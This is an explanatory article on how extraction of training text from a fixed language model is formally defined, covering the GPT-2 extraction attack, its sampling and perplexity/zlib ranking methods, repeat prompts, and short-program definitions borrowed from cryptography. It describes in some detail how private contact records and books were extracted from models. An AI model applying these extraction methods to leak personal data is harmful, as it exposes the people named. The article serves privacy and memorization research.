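# When a training text counts as extracted from a fixed model: the formal definitions and why simple ones fail

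## What it means to extract a training text from a model

To extract a training text from a language model is to recover from the model a text that its developers used to train it. A language model is a program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers fit millions or billions of numbers to a very large body of existing writing until the predictions are good. Most of what the model then writes is new, but some of it matches the training data word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020; USENIX Security Symposium 2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-2. They selected 1,800 likely candidates and, with OpenAI's help, confirmed that 604 were training text. These included news headlines, software licences, and one private individual's name, postal address, email address, telephone number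 and fax number.

People whose private details or copyrighted books went into training data have an interest in whether those texts can be extracted, but researchers do not agree on what counts as extraction. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, a survey that now covers work up to the end of 2025, found no universally accepted definition even of the related idea of memorization. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction*, tried to define the recovery of training data mathematically and came to doubt that a single definition exists. Every attempt seemed either to include cases that do not "feel like" reconstruction or to exclude cases that do.

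### What a language model computes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine only the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next after a given sequence. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model whose training data include fairy tales, which will probably rank "time" highest after "once upon a". The user supplies a sequence called the prompt, and the program running the model adds text called the continuation. The program computes the probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

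The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities at each step. For a prompt p and a continuation x made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ,

P(x | p) = P(x₁ | p) × P(x₂ | p, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | p, x₁ … xₙ₋₁).

A decoding rule, separate from the weights, determines how the program picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same continuation every time, apart from small differences between computers. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can give a different text on each run. A common variant, top-k sampling, draws only from the k most probable tokens, often with k = 40. The generation probability of a text is the probability that the model outputs exactly that text under a given prompt and decoding rule. Under greedy decoding, it is either 1 or 0.

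The choice of decoding rule makes a large difference. If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding prints the passage on every run, while plain sampling prints it with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about once in 194 runs. At a probability of 0.99 per token, sampling succeeds in about 60 per cent of runs. A claim that a model "produces" a text is therefore incomplete without the decoding rule and, if the rule is random, the number of attempts.

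The prompt matters at least as much. When Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "3.14159", greedy decoding continued with the first 25 digits of π. With the same weights and decoding method, the prompt "pi is 3.14159" produced 799 digits.

### In the data, in the model, in the output

Someone who recognises their own paragraph in a model's output may be making any of three claims, and evidence that supports one can be weak support for another.

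A text is a member if the training data contained it or a near copy of it. Otherwise, it is a non-member. Near copies count because changing the punctuation or dividing the text into tokens differently does not alter what the model had the chance to learn (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026, *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*).

A model has memorized a training text when its weights hold information about that text beyond whatever makes similar, unseen text predictable. The comparison with unseen text is needed because any competent model can predict a good deal of text it was not trained on. The boundary is hard to draw. Given the prompt "My address is 1 Main Street, San Francisco CA", GPT-2 supplied 94107, a correct postal code for the city. Carlini and colleagues grant that this is memorization "in some abstract form", then look for a narrower definition that would single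 out the cases a developer did not intend. The word "memorization" also invites a comparison with students and exams that nobody in the field intends. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, call it an unfortunate name for a technical property, which is that the model places unusually high probability on particular sequences from its training data.

Extraction means that someone can get a memorized text from the model's outputs, so it is a narrower notion than memorization. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) use "memorization" for reconstruction by any means and "extraction" for reconstruction in generated text. A researcher might in principle find a memorized text by examining the weights, but in practice prompting is the main tool, since nobody can yet point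 to the part of the weights that holds a given paragraph.

Two novels in the training data of Meta's Llama models show that membership in the training data does not imply extraction. Given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page book, which Lemley and Cooper put at a 99.2 per cent match. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. Prompts of various lengths from its first pages produced only plausible prose in a similar style. One continuation did name the hero, James Stark, whom the prompt had not mentioned, so the model held some information about the book, but the name could equally have come from reviews or fan pages.

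The failure also doesn't show that the model had memorized none of *Sandman Slim*. A better prompt might have worked, as it did for the digits of π. A failed extraction is only weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized a text, especially when the researcher has tried few prompts and decoding rules.

Inferring that an extracted text was memorized, and therefore was in the training data, looks much safer than the reverse inference. Lemley and Cooper make the step from extraction to memorization true by definition, because they count a matching output as extraction only if the model memorized the text. But a model can also output a training text because the prompt contained it or because the words were easy to guess, so someone still has to decide which matching outputs count as extraction.

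### One finished model or the procedure that made it

A training procedure takes a dataset and returns a model, with some randomness along the way. Cohen and colleagues use different verbs for two questions about whether training data leaks. They use "reconstruct" when the dataset is drawn at random and the question is whether the procedure tends to leak its data, considering all the models it might have returned. They use "extract" when the dataset and the model are both already fixed and the question is whether one particular text can be obtained from that model.

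Definitions that judge the training procedure compare models that do not all exist. For example, *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) proposes counterfactual memorization, which is the average performance on a text among models trained on it minus the average among models trained without it. This directly measures the effect of training on the text, but it requires many training runs.

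A single model cannot replace those runs. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) shows why with a hypothetical example. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. Suppose the loss on one text is 0 in half of all models that never trained on it and 1 in the other half, while the loss on every other unseen text is always 1. An investigator whose one model has a loss of 0 on this text sees that it has a lower loss than all the unseen texts and concludes that it was in the training data. But half of the models trained without the text would also have a loss of 0 on it, and the investigator could discover this only through further training runs.

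Yet the people with most reason to ask about extraction can seldom do further training runs. An attacker has a chatbot, or at best its weights, and may not know how the developer trained it. An outside auditor can download Llama, but not its whole training set. An author in court against a developer has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues note that the training set is usually unknown and the procedure often proprietary, and that retraining a large model would be prohibitively expensive even if both were public. Researchers who study membership do sometimes train "reference models" for comparison. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* that this takes from one or two to several hundred models, depending on the method, and that the field often regards the approach as impractical because even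 one reference model of modern size is so expensive to train.

We would have reason to judge the fixed model even if we didn't have to. If a model in public use outputs a person's telephone number, that person has suffered a leak, even if most other runs of the same training procedure would have produced models that don't reveal it. Conversely, a careless training procedure may happen to produce a model that has retained nothing of a given text.

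The fixed model is also distinct from the product around it. Services such as ChatGPT and Claude can filter the model's inputs and outputs, so they may block a text that the model has memorized. A definition of extraction from a fixed model concerns the model's weights and the probabilities they determine, which filters don't change.

Zhang and colleagues accept the recovery of long passages as sound proof of training, but this still relies on the counterfactual assumption that a model would almost never regurgitate a long passage it had not trained on. The assumption is very plausible for a long and irregular text. However, it concerns models that nobody has trained, and it becomes less plausible as the text gets shorter or more predictable.

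### What a definition has to tell apart

Let y be the fixed model and x the target string, the text that someone claims can be extracted. An extraction program A receives y and returns some output, for instance by sending the model a prompt and passing on the continuation. An extraction relation R specifies which outputs count as recovering x. The simplest choice of R is an exact match, but this is often too strict. Much of the difference between Llama's *Harry Potter* and the researchers' copy came from American spelling in place of British, and few readers would say that this meant the book had not been extracted. Cohen and colleagues ask what it means for x to be extractable from y, aiming to capture the intuition that x is somehow encoded in y.

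If the model file contained the training text verbatim, any useful definition would have to count a program that copied it out as extracting it. A definition must also reject cases where the attacker supplies the text, either in the prompt or in the program's code, however closely the output matches it.

Most of the difficulty comes from texts that neither the attacker supplied nor the model stored. Some strings are so regular that a short instruction can generate them, and others consist of ordinary phrases that a good model would guess. If a definition counts all of these as extraction, then extracting a text is no evidence that the model stored it, but a definition that is too strict in excluding them will miss real leaks. Five test strings, most of them from the research literature, cover these cases.

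- A sentence pasted into the prompt. The attacker writes "Repeat after me" and then the sentence, and a capable chatbot gives it back. In the version that Cooper (2026) uses in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, a note prompted by litigants who hoped to cite an extraction paper, the sentence is the first line of *Harry Potter*. A sentence that the attacker made up a minute earlier would serve as well. A prompt of this kind is a repeat prompt.
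- The characters "34" written 1,000 times. The string, from Cohen and colleagues, is 2,000 characters long, and an instruction of a few words describes it completely. It might well stand on some page in the training data.
- A contact record found on one web page: a private person's name, address and telephone number, which appear together nowhere else in the data. The model for it is the record that came out of GPT-2, although Carlini and colleagues place that one in "just a few documents". Their clear single-document cases include the usernames of six people in an online chat and a long random identifier.
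- A famous quotation. The ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" is short, and countless pages repeat it. A model may have met it thousands of times in slightly different wordings.
- A passage written after training ended. During the 2026 NBA Finals the basketball player Jalen Brunson remarked that one may think about the worst possible scenario but must then go and do something about it. Cooper and colleagues tried the remark on Llama 2 13B, whose training had ended long before. The date makes such a passage a non-member, provided that it does not itself repeat older text, as Suzanne Collins's 2025 novel *Sunrise on the Reaping* does when it quotes Poe's "The Raven".

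## The 2021 definition: some prompt makes the model produce the text

Before they could count what GPT-2 leaked, Carlini and colleagues had to decide what would count. Their Definition 1 makes a string x extractable from a model y if there exists a prompt p such that

x = arg max P(x′ | p), over all strings x′ of length N,

where N is the length of x and P is the probability that y gives to a continuation. In words, x is extractable if, after some prompt, it is the model's most likely continuation of that length. The definition does not mention the training data. Nor does it restrict the prompt, which may be as long as the model can handle and may come from someone who already has a copy of x.

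### The debt to interactive proofs

Carlini and colleagues describe the definition as loosely inspired by work on interactive proofs, in which one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a statement is true. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) developed a theory of how much knowledge such a proof conveys beyond the truth of the statement. Such a theory needs a definition of what it means for a machine to know something. *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) explains the approach that grew out of that work, in which a prover knows the solution to a problem if an efficient algorithm, the knowledge extractor, can compute it by interacting with the prover. In Definition 1, the model corresponds to the prover, the prompt to the extractor and the string to the solution.

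The cryptographic definition has a safeguard that Definition 1 lacks. Lindell's lecture slides *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Knowledge* start from a naive definition, in which a machine M knows a solution w if some machine M′ outputs w. This fails because nothing connects M′ to M, and M′ might have w written into it. Cryptographers therefore require a single extractor, fixed in advance, that works for every statement and every prover able to convince the verifier. Such an extractor can't carry all the solutions in its code, so if the problems are too hard for it to solve alone, any solution it outputs must have come from the prover.

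Carlini and colleagues allow a different prompt for each string, chosen after the string. The prompt can contain the string itself.

### Why greedy decoding replaces the maximum

Nobody can compute the maximum in Definition 1 for a text of useful length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ possible continuations of 50 tokens. Carlini and colleagues therefore allow a decoding rule, such as greedy decoding, to replace the maximum, as long as the rule reflects how people use the model in practice.

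Greedy decoding takes little compute, but it can miss the most likely continuation. Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.6 and "a" a probability of 0.4. After "the" it divides its probability evenly among ten nouns, while after "a" it gives one noun 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with "the" and produces a two-word phrase with probability 0.06, although a phrase starting with "a" has probability 0.36. The practical version of the definition therefore accepts some strings that the formal version rejects, and rejects some that it accepts. The difference can be large. From the same prompt, GPT-2 produced 25 correct digits of π with greedy decoding and 500 with a method similar to beam search, which extends several partial continuations at once and keeps the most likely.

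### k-eidetic memorization

A model that can spell common words or recite a standard software licence has not leaked anything. To single out the more worrying cases, Carlini and colleagues add a condition on rarity. Under their Definition 2, a model has k-eidetic memorized a string x if x is extractable and at most k examples in the training data D contain it:

|{d ∈ D : x ⊆ d}| ≤ k, for some k ≥ 1.

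The name comes from eidetic, or photographic, memory, the ability to recall something after seeing it once. Smaller values of k suggest a more serious leak, though Carlini and colleagues don't specify a value at which memorization becomes harmful. They also consider it worse to memorize a longer string, but leave length out of the definition for simplicity.

An "example" here is a whole document, which for GPT-2 means a web page. A string that appears on only one page therefore has k = 1, even if that page repeats it hundreds of times. Yet repetition within a page strongly affects what a model retains. Carlini and colleagues found a training page that listed Reddit links, all with k = 1, some of them many times over. They gave GPT-2 the links' shared opening and generated 10,000 continuations. The largest version of the model produced every link that occurred at least 33 times, but not those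 that occurred 17 or 8 times.

Rarity is also an imperfect guide to harm. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a company might mention the name of an unreleased product in hundreds of internal documents and the name would still be a secret.

Read literally, the formula also counts any extractable text that appears in no training document as k-eidetic memorized for every k, because zero documents is at most k. Presumably nobody intended this. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey that still lists the notion among current definitions, words it to require that the string come from the training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reserves k-eidetic memorization for "unprompted" leaks and judges it less useful when researchers prompt a model with its own training data.

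### Repeat prompts

In a footnote to Definition 1, Carlini and colleagues concede that it "admits pathological corner cases". Their first example is a prompt that asks the model to repeat a given sentence. If the model does so, it "knows" that sentence under the definition, whatever the sentence is.

Carlini and colleagues point out that forbidding prompts that contain x doesn't work either, because a user can ask a model to put a sentence into lower case. Someone who wants to "extract" the words "meet me on friday" can write "MEET ME ON FRIDAY" and ask for the lower-case version. The prompt doesn't contain the exact target string, but it supplies everything in it. A ban on changes of case would still allow reversed spelling, simple ciphers and sentences cut into two halves for the model to join, and more such workarounds become possible as models get better at following instructions.

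GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions, but today's chatbots are. Cooper and colleagues ran the repeat prompt on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a chat model whose training corpus is public, so they could tell which texts were in it (members) and which were not (non-members). They took the first 50 tokens of each of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from the corpus and 3,000 that postdate it. Their prompt told the model to repeat the text word for word and add nothing. They used greedy decoding and counted only character-for-character matches. The model reproduced 70.1 per cent of the members (95 per cent confidence interval 68.4 to 71.7) and 70.6 per cent of the non-members (69.0 to 72.3).

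A researcher who tested only the members could have correctly reported that 70 per cent of them were extractable under Definition 1. The results for non-members show that this figure measures copying from the prompt. The model's failure to repeat some texts doesn't show that the definition excludes them, because it requires only that some prompt works, and Cooper and colleagues tried a single wording. They go on to base their own definition on comparisons with unseen text.

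Carlini and colleagues took a simpler approach and prompted models "only with short prefixes". In their experiments, the prompt was either a single token marking the start of a text or 5 to 10 tokens from a web page. Each output was 256 tokens long, so the prompt was too short to contain it. The restriction avoids the problem there, but Definition 1 still allows prompts of any length, and the footnote gives no maximum. Cooper and colleagues call the restriction "a workaround rather than a robust fix". Cohen and colleagues later restated it as a requirement that the extraction program be shorter than x.

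### The attack on GPT-2

GPT-2 was a convenient target because OpenAI had trained it on public web pages, so a successful attack would expose only text that was already public. OpenAI had not released the dataset, so Carlini and colleagues could not accidentally design the attack around its contents.

They generated 200,000 samples in each of three ways. The simplest was to start from the start-of-text token and use top-k sampling with k = 40. This kept producing the same texts, so the second method varied the openings by flattening the model's probabilities at the beginning of each sample and restoring them over the first 20 tokens. The third method began each sample with one of the short snippets of web text.

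The next step was to guess which samples came from the training data. At first Carlini and colleagues looked at those with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text x of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)).

A low value means that the model gave the tokens high probabilities. Searching for low values turned up the full text of the MIT software licence and the user guidelines of a streaming site, both of which had probably occurred many times in the training data. It also turned up many false positives. GPT-2 gave high probability to the numbers from 1 to 100, which Carlini and colleagues class as trivial memorization because the sequence is so common. It also gave high probability to phrases such as "I love you" repeated endlessly, whether or not any training document contained the repetitions. Requiring a short prefix does not exclude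 these cases, because the model can produce the text without having stored it, even when the attacker has not supplied it.

To fix this, Carlini and colleagues looked for samples to which GPT-2 gave an unexpectedly high probability, judged against a second measure of how predictable the text was. One such measure was the text's size after compression with zlib, a common compression program. A page of "I love you" repeated compresses to almost nothing, so GPT-2's low perplexity on it is unremarkable. A long random identifier barely compresses, so a model that predicts it well has very likely seen it before. They divided the logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity by the compressed size and looked at the samples with the lowest ratios.

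They made the same kind of comparison with two smaller versions of GPT-2. A smaller model can also count and repeat itself, but it has less capacity to retain a rare web page. They also ranked samples in two other ways, by comparing each sample's perplexity with that of its lower-case version and by measuring the perplexity of its most predictable stretch of 50 tokens.

Carlini and colleagues paired three ways of sampling with six rankings, for 18 combinations. From the top 1,000 candidates in each combination, they took 100 and searched for them on the web. OpenAI then checked them against the training data. In total, 604 candidates (33.5 per cent) were confirmed. The table gives the number confirmed out of 100 for each combination.

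| Ranking | Start token only | Varied openings | Web-text prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with GPT-2 Small | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with GPT-2 Medium | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Compared with zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Best 50-token stretch | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Compared with lower-case version | 53 | 22 | 60 |

The filters clearly helped, and they found different kinds of text. The zlib ranking tended to select fairly common text, such as headlines and licences, and found only one random-looking string. The comparisons with the Small and Medium models found 13 and 10 such strings, respectively. Among all 604 texts, 16 contained the contact details of private individuals. But ten were lists of numbers, a category that includes dates and familiar sequences. Text of this kind can appear in both the training data and the output without the model having stored any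 particular page.

Definition 1 includes none of this filtering. If one random sample is enough to show that a model produces a text, all 600,000 samples were extractable, because GPT-2 had produced each after a short prefix. Only the rankings and OpenAI's records distinguished the 604 from the rest. Peter Gerdes, in a reader comment on Schneier on Security's *Extracting GPT's Training Data* (2023), raised this objection to a later definition with the same weakness. A model that has merely learned to talk like a person will produce common sentences after short prompts, and each one that happens to be in the training data will count as extracted.

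The restriction to short prefixes also excludes some of the best evidence. Carlini and colleagues found 273 texts using web-text prefixes. When they reused the same prefixes, the model did not reliably reproduce any of the texts, but it reproduced nearly all of them with high probability when the prompt was everything that preceded the text in its original document. Such a prompt can be long without containing the text, but a rule against long prompts excludes it along with the repeat prompt.

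Recent models still reproduce training text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports on roughly 1,000 prompts to OLMo 3, a newer model in the OLMo series, with ten outputs for each. Of these outputs, 1.28 per cent contained either a full match of at least 20 tokens with training text or a matching stretch of at least 50 tokens. Prompts that produced any match did so in about seven of their ten outputs on average, so the matches were not due to chance in sampling.

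### The five test strings

As written, Definition 1 makes each of the five test strings extractable from any model that will repeat it on request. This includes the private contact record, which would count as extractable even if the model had not been trained on it.

Allowing only short prefixes correctly rules out a sentence that the attacker has just made up, because a prompt that contains the sentence is longer than the sentence. But the 1,000 repetitions of "34" remain extractable, since a prompt of a few repetitions would probably start the model looping. The model would not have to stop in the right place, because Definition 1 compares only continuations of length N. In an informal check, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B similarly gave high probability to further repetitions of the nonsense phrase "green pizza telescope".

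The definition works best for the contact record. That example is modelled on a real record that GPT-2 produced without the attacker supplying it, and a record found on only one page meets the rarity condition with k = 1. But a short prefix could easily fail to elicit a memorized record if the model produces it only when given the text that precedes it on the page.

The rarity condition gives the wrong result for the other strings. With k = 1, it excludes the widely repeated Gretzky quotation. If repeat prompts are allowed, it includes the made-up sentence and Jalen Brunson's remark from 2026, because neither occurs in any training document.

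Without repeat prompts, whether the two sports quotations count as extracted depends on what "short" means. A limit of 10 tokens is strict for a 256-token output, but the Gretzky line is only 17 tokens long in Llama 2's vocabulary, so a 10-token prompt could contain more than half of it. Brunson's remark is 23 tokens long and is a non-member, yet Cooper and colleagues used an automated search to find a 22-token prompt after which Llama 2 13B gives it a high probability. That prompt contains several of the remark's words.

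## The general definition: some short program recovers the text from the model

Definition 1 covers one way of getting a text out of a model, which is to supply a prompt and take the most likely continuation. An attacker who has the weights can also run calculations on them directly, and some models leak training data without producing any text. Cohen and colleagues therefore state a more general form, their Definition 1.10, which they present as the common pattern of earlier definitions. This definition counts x as extractable from y when at least one efficient program A satisfies

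R(x, A(y)) = 1,

where R(x, z) = 1 means that the output z counts as recovering x.

The program may prompt the model, copy text out of its file, or use a quite different method. Cohen and colleagues discuss an attack by Haim and colleagues on networks that only sort images into two classes, such as vehicles and animals, and so can't be prompted for a picture. The attack instead solves an optimisation problem based on the network's weights, and the solution contains good approximations of many training images. Unlike Definition 1, Definition 1.10 covers attacks of this kind.

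### Recovering an image

The relation R matters most for images. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, studied models that generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, usually guided by a caption. Two high-resolution pictures can look the same and still differ in many pixels, so an exact match is the wrong test. Under their definition, an image x is extractable if there exists "an efficient algorithm A (that does not receive x as input)" whose output z satisfies

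ℓ(x, z) ≤ δ.

Here ℓ is a distance between images. Nasr and colleagues mostly use the square root of the average squared difference between pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold δ is the largest distance at which two images still count as the same.

When prompted with "Ann Graham Lotz", the model Stable Diffusion produced a near copy, at a distance of 0.031, of a training photograph captioned with that name. When prompted with "A Photograph of Barack Obama", it produced a recognisable picture of him, but the closest training images were more than 0.3 away. Nasr and colleagues do not count the second picture as extracted, although they note that recognisable new pictures of someone can also harm their privacy.

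Their attack on Stable Diffusion is an example of A. They took the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training data and generated 500 pictures from the caption of each, 175 million in total. Different random noise normally produces different pictures, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they predicted that those pictures reproduced a training image. To avoid matching pictures that merely shared a grey background, they divided each picture into 16 tiles and compared two pictures by the pair of corresponding tiles that differed most. Their attacks on Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen recovered more than a hundred near copies of training images.

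The same code served for every caption, and none of the training images was in it. The definition would have accepted much less.

### Why every text satisfies the definition

Definition 1.10 is vacuous, because it makes every text extractable from every model. To prove this, take any x and any y, and let A be the program that ignores its input and prints x. Then A(y) = x. Any sensible R accepts an exact copy, so R(x, A(y)) = 1. For the sentence "Meet me on Friday", the whole program in the programming language Python is

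`print("Meet me on Friday")`

This is a constant-output program, so it "extracts" the sentence equally well from GPT-2, an untrained network or an empty file. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the definition is formally "meaningless".

The definition still fails if it is limited to members, because every member would be extractable from every model. "Extractable" would then mean only "in the training data".

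The fault lies in the order of the quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there exists". Definition 1.10 starts from a particular x and then looks for a program. The claim that all texts are extractable therefore has the form

for every x there exists A such that R(x, A(y)) = 1,

in which A may depend on x. Reversing the order gives

there exists A such that for every x, R(x, A(y)) = 1,

which is far too strict. With the model fixed, a program that uses no randomness has only one output, so it cannot recover two unrelated texts. A compromise would be to fix the main program in advance and let the attacker add a hint s after seeing x. The hint could be a prompt, a caption or a position in the file:

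there exists A such that for every x there exists s with R(x, A(y, s)) = 1.

But A could then be a program that prints its hint, and the attacker could choose s = x, because anything the attacker may choose after seeing the text can contain the text.

The conditions already in the definitions do not prevent this. The efficiency condition rules out programs that take too long to run, but a constant-output program takes about one step per character, and hardly any program is faster. Nasr and colleagues added the condition that A must not receive x as input, which blocks a program that takes the image as input and returns it, but not one whose code already contains the image. Anyone can turn the first program into the second by writing the input into the code.

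Forbidding programs that contain x fails in the same way as forbidding prompts that contain x, because the program could store x backwards and reverse it before printing.

It also isn't enough to require that the program use the model, so that it fails when given a different one. Suppose x is n bits long, and let u be the first n bits of the model file. The attacker writes down a string s that has a 1 wherever x and u differ and a 0 wherever they agree. The program contains only s. It reads u from the model and flips the bits where s has a 1, which produces x. If the model file begins with different bits, the program prints something else. The program therefore depends on the model and its code need not contain x, but the attacker can write such a program for any text.

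The string s is as long as x, however, so the attacker has had to bring along as much information as before.

### The same problem with hash functions

Cryptographers face a version of this problem with hash functions. A hash function turns an input of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length (160 bits for SHA-1). A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same fingerprint. Digital signatures rely on collisions being hard to find, because the signer usually signs a document's fingerprint, and the signature would also be valid for any other document with the same fingerprint.

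For every hash function, some efficient program outputs a collision, so collision resistance can't be defined as the absence of such a program. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway 2006) explains why. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 strings of at most n bits but only 2ⁿ fingerprints of n bits, so at least two of the strings must share a fingerprint. A program with those two strings written into it outputs a collision almost at once, and this program exists even if nobody knows the strings. For SHA-1, the two strings together would take up no more than 40 bytes.

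The usual solution is to replace the single function with a family of functions H_K, one for each value of a public key K. Cryptographers then measure the probability that a program C succeeds when K is random:

Pr[C(K) outputs X and X′ with X ≠ X′ and H_K(X) = H_K(X′)].

Because C is chosen before K, an attacker can't write the right collision into C. But Rogaway objects that this describes SHA-1 poorly. NIST, the American standards agency that published SHA-1, never indicated that it had picked the function at random from a family, and a codebreaker aims to find a collision in that one function.

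A similar repair for extraction would treat the model as a random draw from the models the training procedure could have produced. An attacker would have to write A before the draw, which would defeat constant-output programs. However, the definition would then apply to the training procedure rather than the fixed model.

Rogaway's own solution keeps the single hash function but requires a security proof to give an explicit recipe that turns any attack on a scheme, such as a signature scheme that uses the function, into a collision. Cryptographers traditionally prove only that if an efficient attack on the scheme exists, so does an efficient program that finds collisions. For a single hash function this is worthless, because such a program exists anyway. With an explicit recipe, anyone who knew how to break the scheme would also know how to find a collision, so confidence in the scheme can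 rest on people's failure to find one.

This approach depends on human ignorance, which gives much less protection for extraction than for collisions. People may be unable to write the program that prints a collision, but a researcher who reports that x is extractable normally already has a copy of x and can write the constant-output program in a minute.

*Multi-Collision Resistance* (Bitansky, Kalai and Paneth, 2017) offers a solution that carries over better. A program may have collisions written into it, but only as many as its description has room for. The paper therefore requires that no efficient program can find many more colliding inputs than its own description could hold. The limit depends on the size of the description, not on the running time. If a short program printed a huge number of inputs with the same fingerprint, it could not have stored them all, so it must have exploited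 a weakness in the function. The paper suggests thinking of this as a compression problem, in which the question is whether a short description can later expand into a long solution.

The same reasoning seems to apply to extraction. If a program outputs much more text than it could have stored, the rest probably came from the model.

### Requiring a short program

The corresponding repair to Definition 1.10 is to require A to be shorter than x. Cohen and colleagues restate the 2021 limit on prefixes as this requirement.

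A prompt becomes part of a program when someone writes it into the code. Suppose that y comes packaged as a function that takes a prompt and returns the greedy continuation. A complete extraction program in Python is then

`lambda y:y("pi is 3.14159")`

The prompt is 13 characters long and the code around it adds 14, so the whole program is 27 characters. With GPT-2, it recovers the 799 digits of π that Carlini and colleagues obtained from the same prompt.

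A limit on the length of the program can allow an attack that a limit on the length of the prompt might exclude. For example, a prompt that repeats the word "poem" 1,000 times is 5,000 characters long with its spaces, but the code `"poem "*1000` produces it in 12. The two limits have the same effect on a prompt that consists of a long passage from a web page, because the program usually has to contain the whole passage.

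The rule also depends on how the model is packaged. If y is only a file of weights, the program must include the code that runs the network. That code takes thousands of characters, so the program could not be shorter than a postal address. Bitansky and colleagues raise a similar objection to a proposal in cryptography to consider only attack programs shorter than the hash function's input. They note that in practice an attacker's program may well be longer.

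One solution is to fix the general-purpose code in advance and count only what the attacker adds for a particular text. Another is to compare the program's length with that of everything it recovers. Cohen and colleagues do this for the attack on GPT-2, comparing the attack code with the whole list of interesting texts it found. A few thousand characters of code matter little if the list contains hundreds of passages.

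If some code doesn't count toward the program's length, though, the attacker must not be able to hide the text in that code. Cohen and colleagues point out that for any text x, one could invent a programming language in which a single command outputs x. The language and the uncounted code must therefore be fixed before anyone chooses x.

### What the length of a program can prove

For random strings, a simple count supports the rule. A program is itself a string of bits, and the number of strings with at most n − 20 bits is

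1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁹ − 1.

Each program has at most one output when it runs on a given model. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁹ programs of n − 20 bits or fewer, so they can print fewer than one in 2¹⁹ (524,288) of the 2ⁿ strings that are n bits long. This holds for a model of any size, because the limit depends only on the number of programs.

Suppose that a website gave one of its users a long random identifier, and that a program 20 bits shorter than the identifier recovers it from y. If the model had no connection with the identifier, the chance that any such program exists would be less than one in 500,000. Each further 10 bits saved would make the coincidence about 1,000 times less likely. A much better explanation is that the identifier, or something derived from it, was in the training data.

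Cohen and colleagues construct an example in which the program and the model each supply part of the text. The target x is a random string of d⁴ bits. The "model" is a copy of x without its last d² bits, and the program contains those bits and adds them to the end. With d = 10, the model supplies 9,900 bits, and the program contains the other 100 plus a small fixed amount of code. The program's length limits how much of the text it can contain.

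Like the limit on prefixes, the rule excludes a sentence that the attacker has just made up, because a program that prompts the model to repeat the sentence has to contain all of it.

If the contact record is 120 characters long and the code around the prompt takes 14, the prompt can have up to 105 characters. The record counts as extracted if a prompt that short is enough to produce it, but not if the prompt has to include most of the web page leading up to it.

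The two sports quotations are so short that the outcome depends on whether the code counts toward the program's length. The Gretzky line has 41 characters, so 14 characters of code leave at most 26 for the prompt, which might be just enough to ask for a famous saying of his. For Jalen Brunson's remark, the prompt that Cooper and colleagues found is only one token shorter than the remark. That token saves fewer characters than the code adds, so a program using their prompt is too long to qualify. If only the prompt's tokens count, the prompt is short enough, and a text from after the end of training becomes extractable.

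### Long texts with short programs

The remaining test string is "34" written 1,000 times, which Cohen and colleagues use to show that a short program can still be a constant-output program. In Python,

`print("34"*1000)`

has 16 characters and prints 2,000. It makes no use of any model. The string satisfies the short-program rule for every y, just as it satisfied the definition without the rule.

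This is consistent with the count of programs. Fewer than one string in 500,000 has a program 20 bits shorter than itself, but nearly all strings are gibberish. The texts that people write and publish have patterns, so many of them are among the exceptions. The table gives more examples of texts that Python can print without a model.

| Text | Characters printed | Characters in the program |
|---|---|---|
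| "34" written 1,000 times | 2,000 | 16 |
| The numbers from 1 to 100, with spaces | 291 | 20 |
| π to 800 decimal places, without the point | 801 | 67 |
| "The Zen of Python" | more than 800 | 11 |

The program for the numbers is `print(*range(1,101))`. Carlini and colleagues had to filter this sequence out of GPT-2's samples.

The digits of π look random, but a program can calculate them by adding up a series:

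```
x=p=2*10**810;k=1
while x:x=x*k//(2*k+1);p+=x;k+=1
print(p//10**10)
```

GPT-2 almost certainly learned its 799 digits from web pages rather than calculating them. But the extraction program being short doesn't show this, because a short program can produce the digits without GPT-2.

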